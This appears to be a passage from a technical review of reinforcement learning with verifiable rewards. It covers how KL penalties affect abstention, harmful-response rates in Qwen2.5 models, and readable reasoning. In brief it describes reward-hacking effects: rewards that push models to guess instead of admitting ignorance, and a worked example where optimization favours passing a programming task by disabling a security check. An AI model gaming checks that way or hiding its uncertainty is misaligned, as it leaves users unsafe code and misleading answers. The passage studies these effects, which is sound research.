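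The reward can discourage a behavior, such as admitting ignorance, even when the reference has it and the training prompts call for it. A right-or-wrong reward gives a model nothing for declining to answer, whereas a guess is sometimes right and earns the reward. Suppose the reference is right 20 per cent of the time, wrong 50 per cent and declines 30 per cent. At β = 0.1, the tilted distribution declines less than once in 10,000 attempts. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made DeepSeek's model decline fewer questions. It proposes rewarding well-judged abstention directly.

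### Safety before and after reasoning training

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 1,418 harmful or sensitive prompts to Qwen2.5 models before and after reasoning training, and used a classifier to identify harmful responses. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning. The results differed between starting models, as can be seen in the largest prompt set (1,000 prompts).

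| Starting model | Harmful responses before training (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6 | 52.6 and 38.0 (two models) | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1 | 28.2 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3 | 17.1 (mathematics), 14.9 (code) | |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9 | 15.7 | 27.5 and 50.3 (two models) |

The improvement came from the mathematics model, which gave harmful responses most of the time and had little safety to lose. The instruction-tuned models started out safer, and all became somewhat less safe on these prompts. The 32-billion-parameter model's increase of 5.8 points is nearly four standard errors, but its changes on the four smaller sets were at most 2.5 points and went in both directions. Reinforcement learning reduced safety far less than supervised fine-tuning from the same starting model. However, other groups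 had trained the two supervised models on different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

Supervised fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes this to disruption of a mechanism that routes the model's output towards refusal, and argues that the same mechanism explains why safety training can be recovered. If so, a lower refusal rate is still harmful, but the model may not have permanently lost the ability to refuse.

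Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why reinforcement learning preserves safety. At the KL-regularized optimum, the change in the probability of a safe response is

Cov(s, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

where s is 1 for a safe response and 0 otherwise, and both the covariance and the average are over the reference's responses. If safety and correctness are unrelated under the reference, the change is zero. They need not be unrelated. Suppose the reference solves a programming task safely 20 per cent of the time and by disabling a security check another 20 per cent, and its failed attempts are safe in five cases out of six. Its responses are then safe 70 per cent of the time. At β = 1 the optimal policy is safe 62 per cent of the time, and as β approaches zero this falls to 50 per cent.

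For such cases, they prove that the change cannot exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence from the reference. With a right-or-wrong reward and a small β, this limit is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the reference's success rate. If the reference succeeds half the time or less, the limit is at least 1, so it doesn't restrict the change. The theory describes the optimum only on prompts that have a reward, so it can't predict how mathematics training affects refusals on prompts that never appeared in training.

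Cho and colleagues used a small KL penalty, with β between 0.0001 and 0.001, for the models they trained themselves. Harmful responses from the 32-billion-parameter model still increased, and the researchers did not test other values of β. *Retaining by Doing* compared β = 0.05 with β = 0 and included two safety tests in its measure of forgetting. However, it averaged these with three tests of other abilities, so a loss of 5 points on one safety test would have moved the average by only 1 point. Neither study both varied β and reported refusals separately, so it is unclear whether a stronger penalty would have kept the larger model as safe as it was before this training.

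### Readable reasoning

Rewards based only on the final answer also don't encourage reasoning that people can follow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese despite its KL penalty, and DeepSeek addressed this by rewarding consistent language directly. It is unclear whether the mixing was drift, because the reference model may also have mixed languages.

A KL penalty averaged over tokens, as in GRPO, would only weakly discourage language switching, even if the reference model rarely switched. Suppose the reference switches once in 1,000 tokens and the policy once in 100. A 5,000-token chain of reasoning would then contain about 50 switches instead of 5, but this would add only 0.014 nats per token to the KL divergence, or a penalty of 0.0006 at β = 0.04.

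Reasoning can also deteriorate within one language. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes training on cybersecurity, mathematics and instruction following, with β = 0.02 and the supervised model as the reference. Its developers found that rewarding only the final answer encouraged degenerate reasoning, so in addition to the KL penalty they penalized reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive. These cases support rewarding readable text directly, but they do not measure how much a KL penalty contributes, because neither these developers nor DeepSeek report how readability changes with β.
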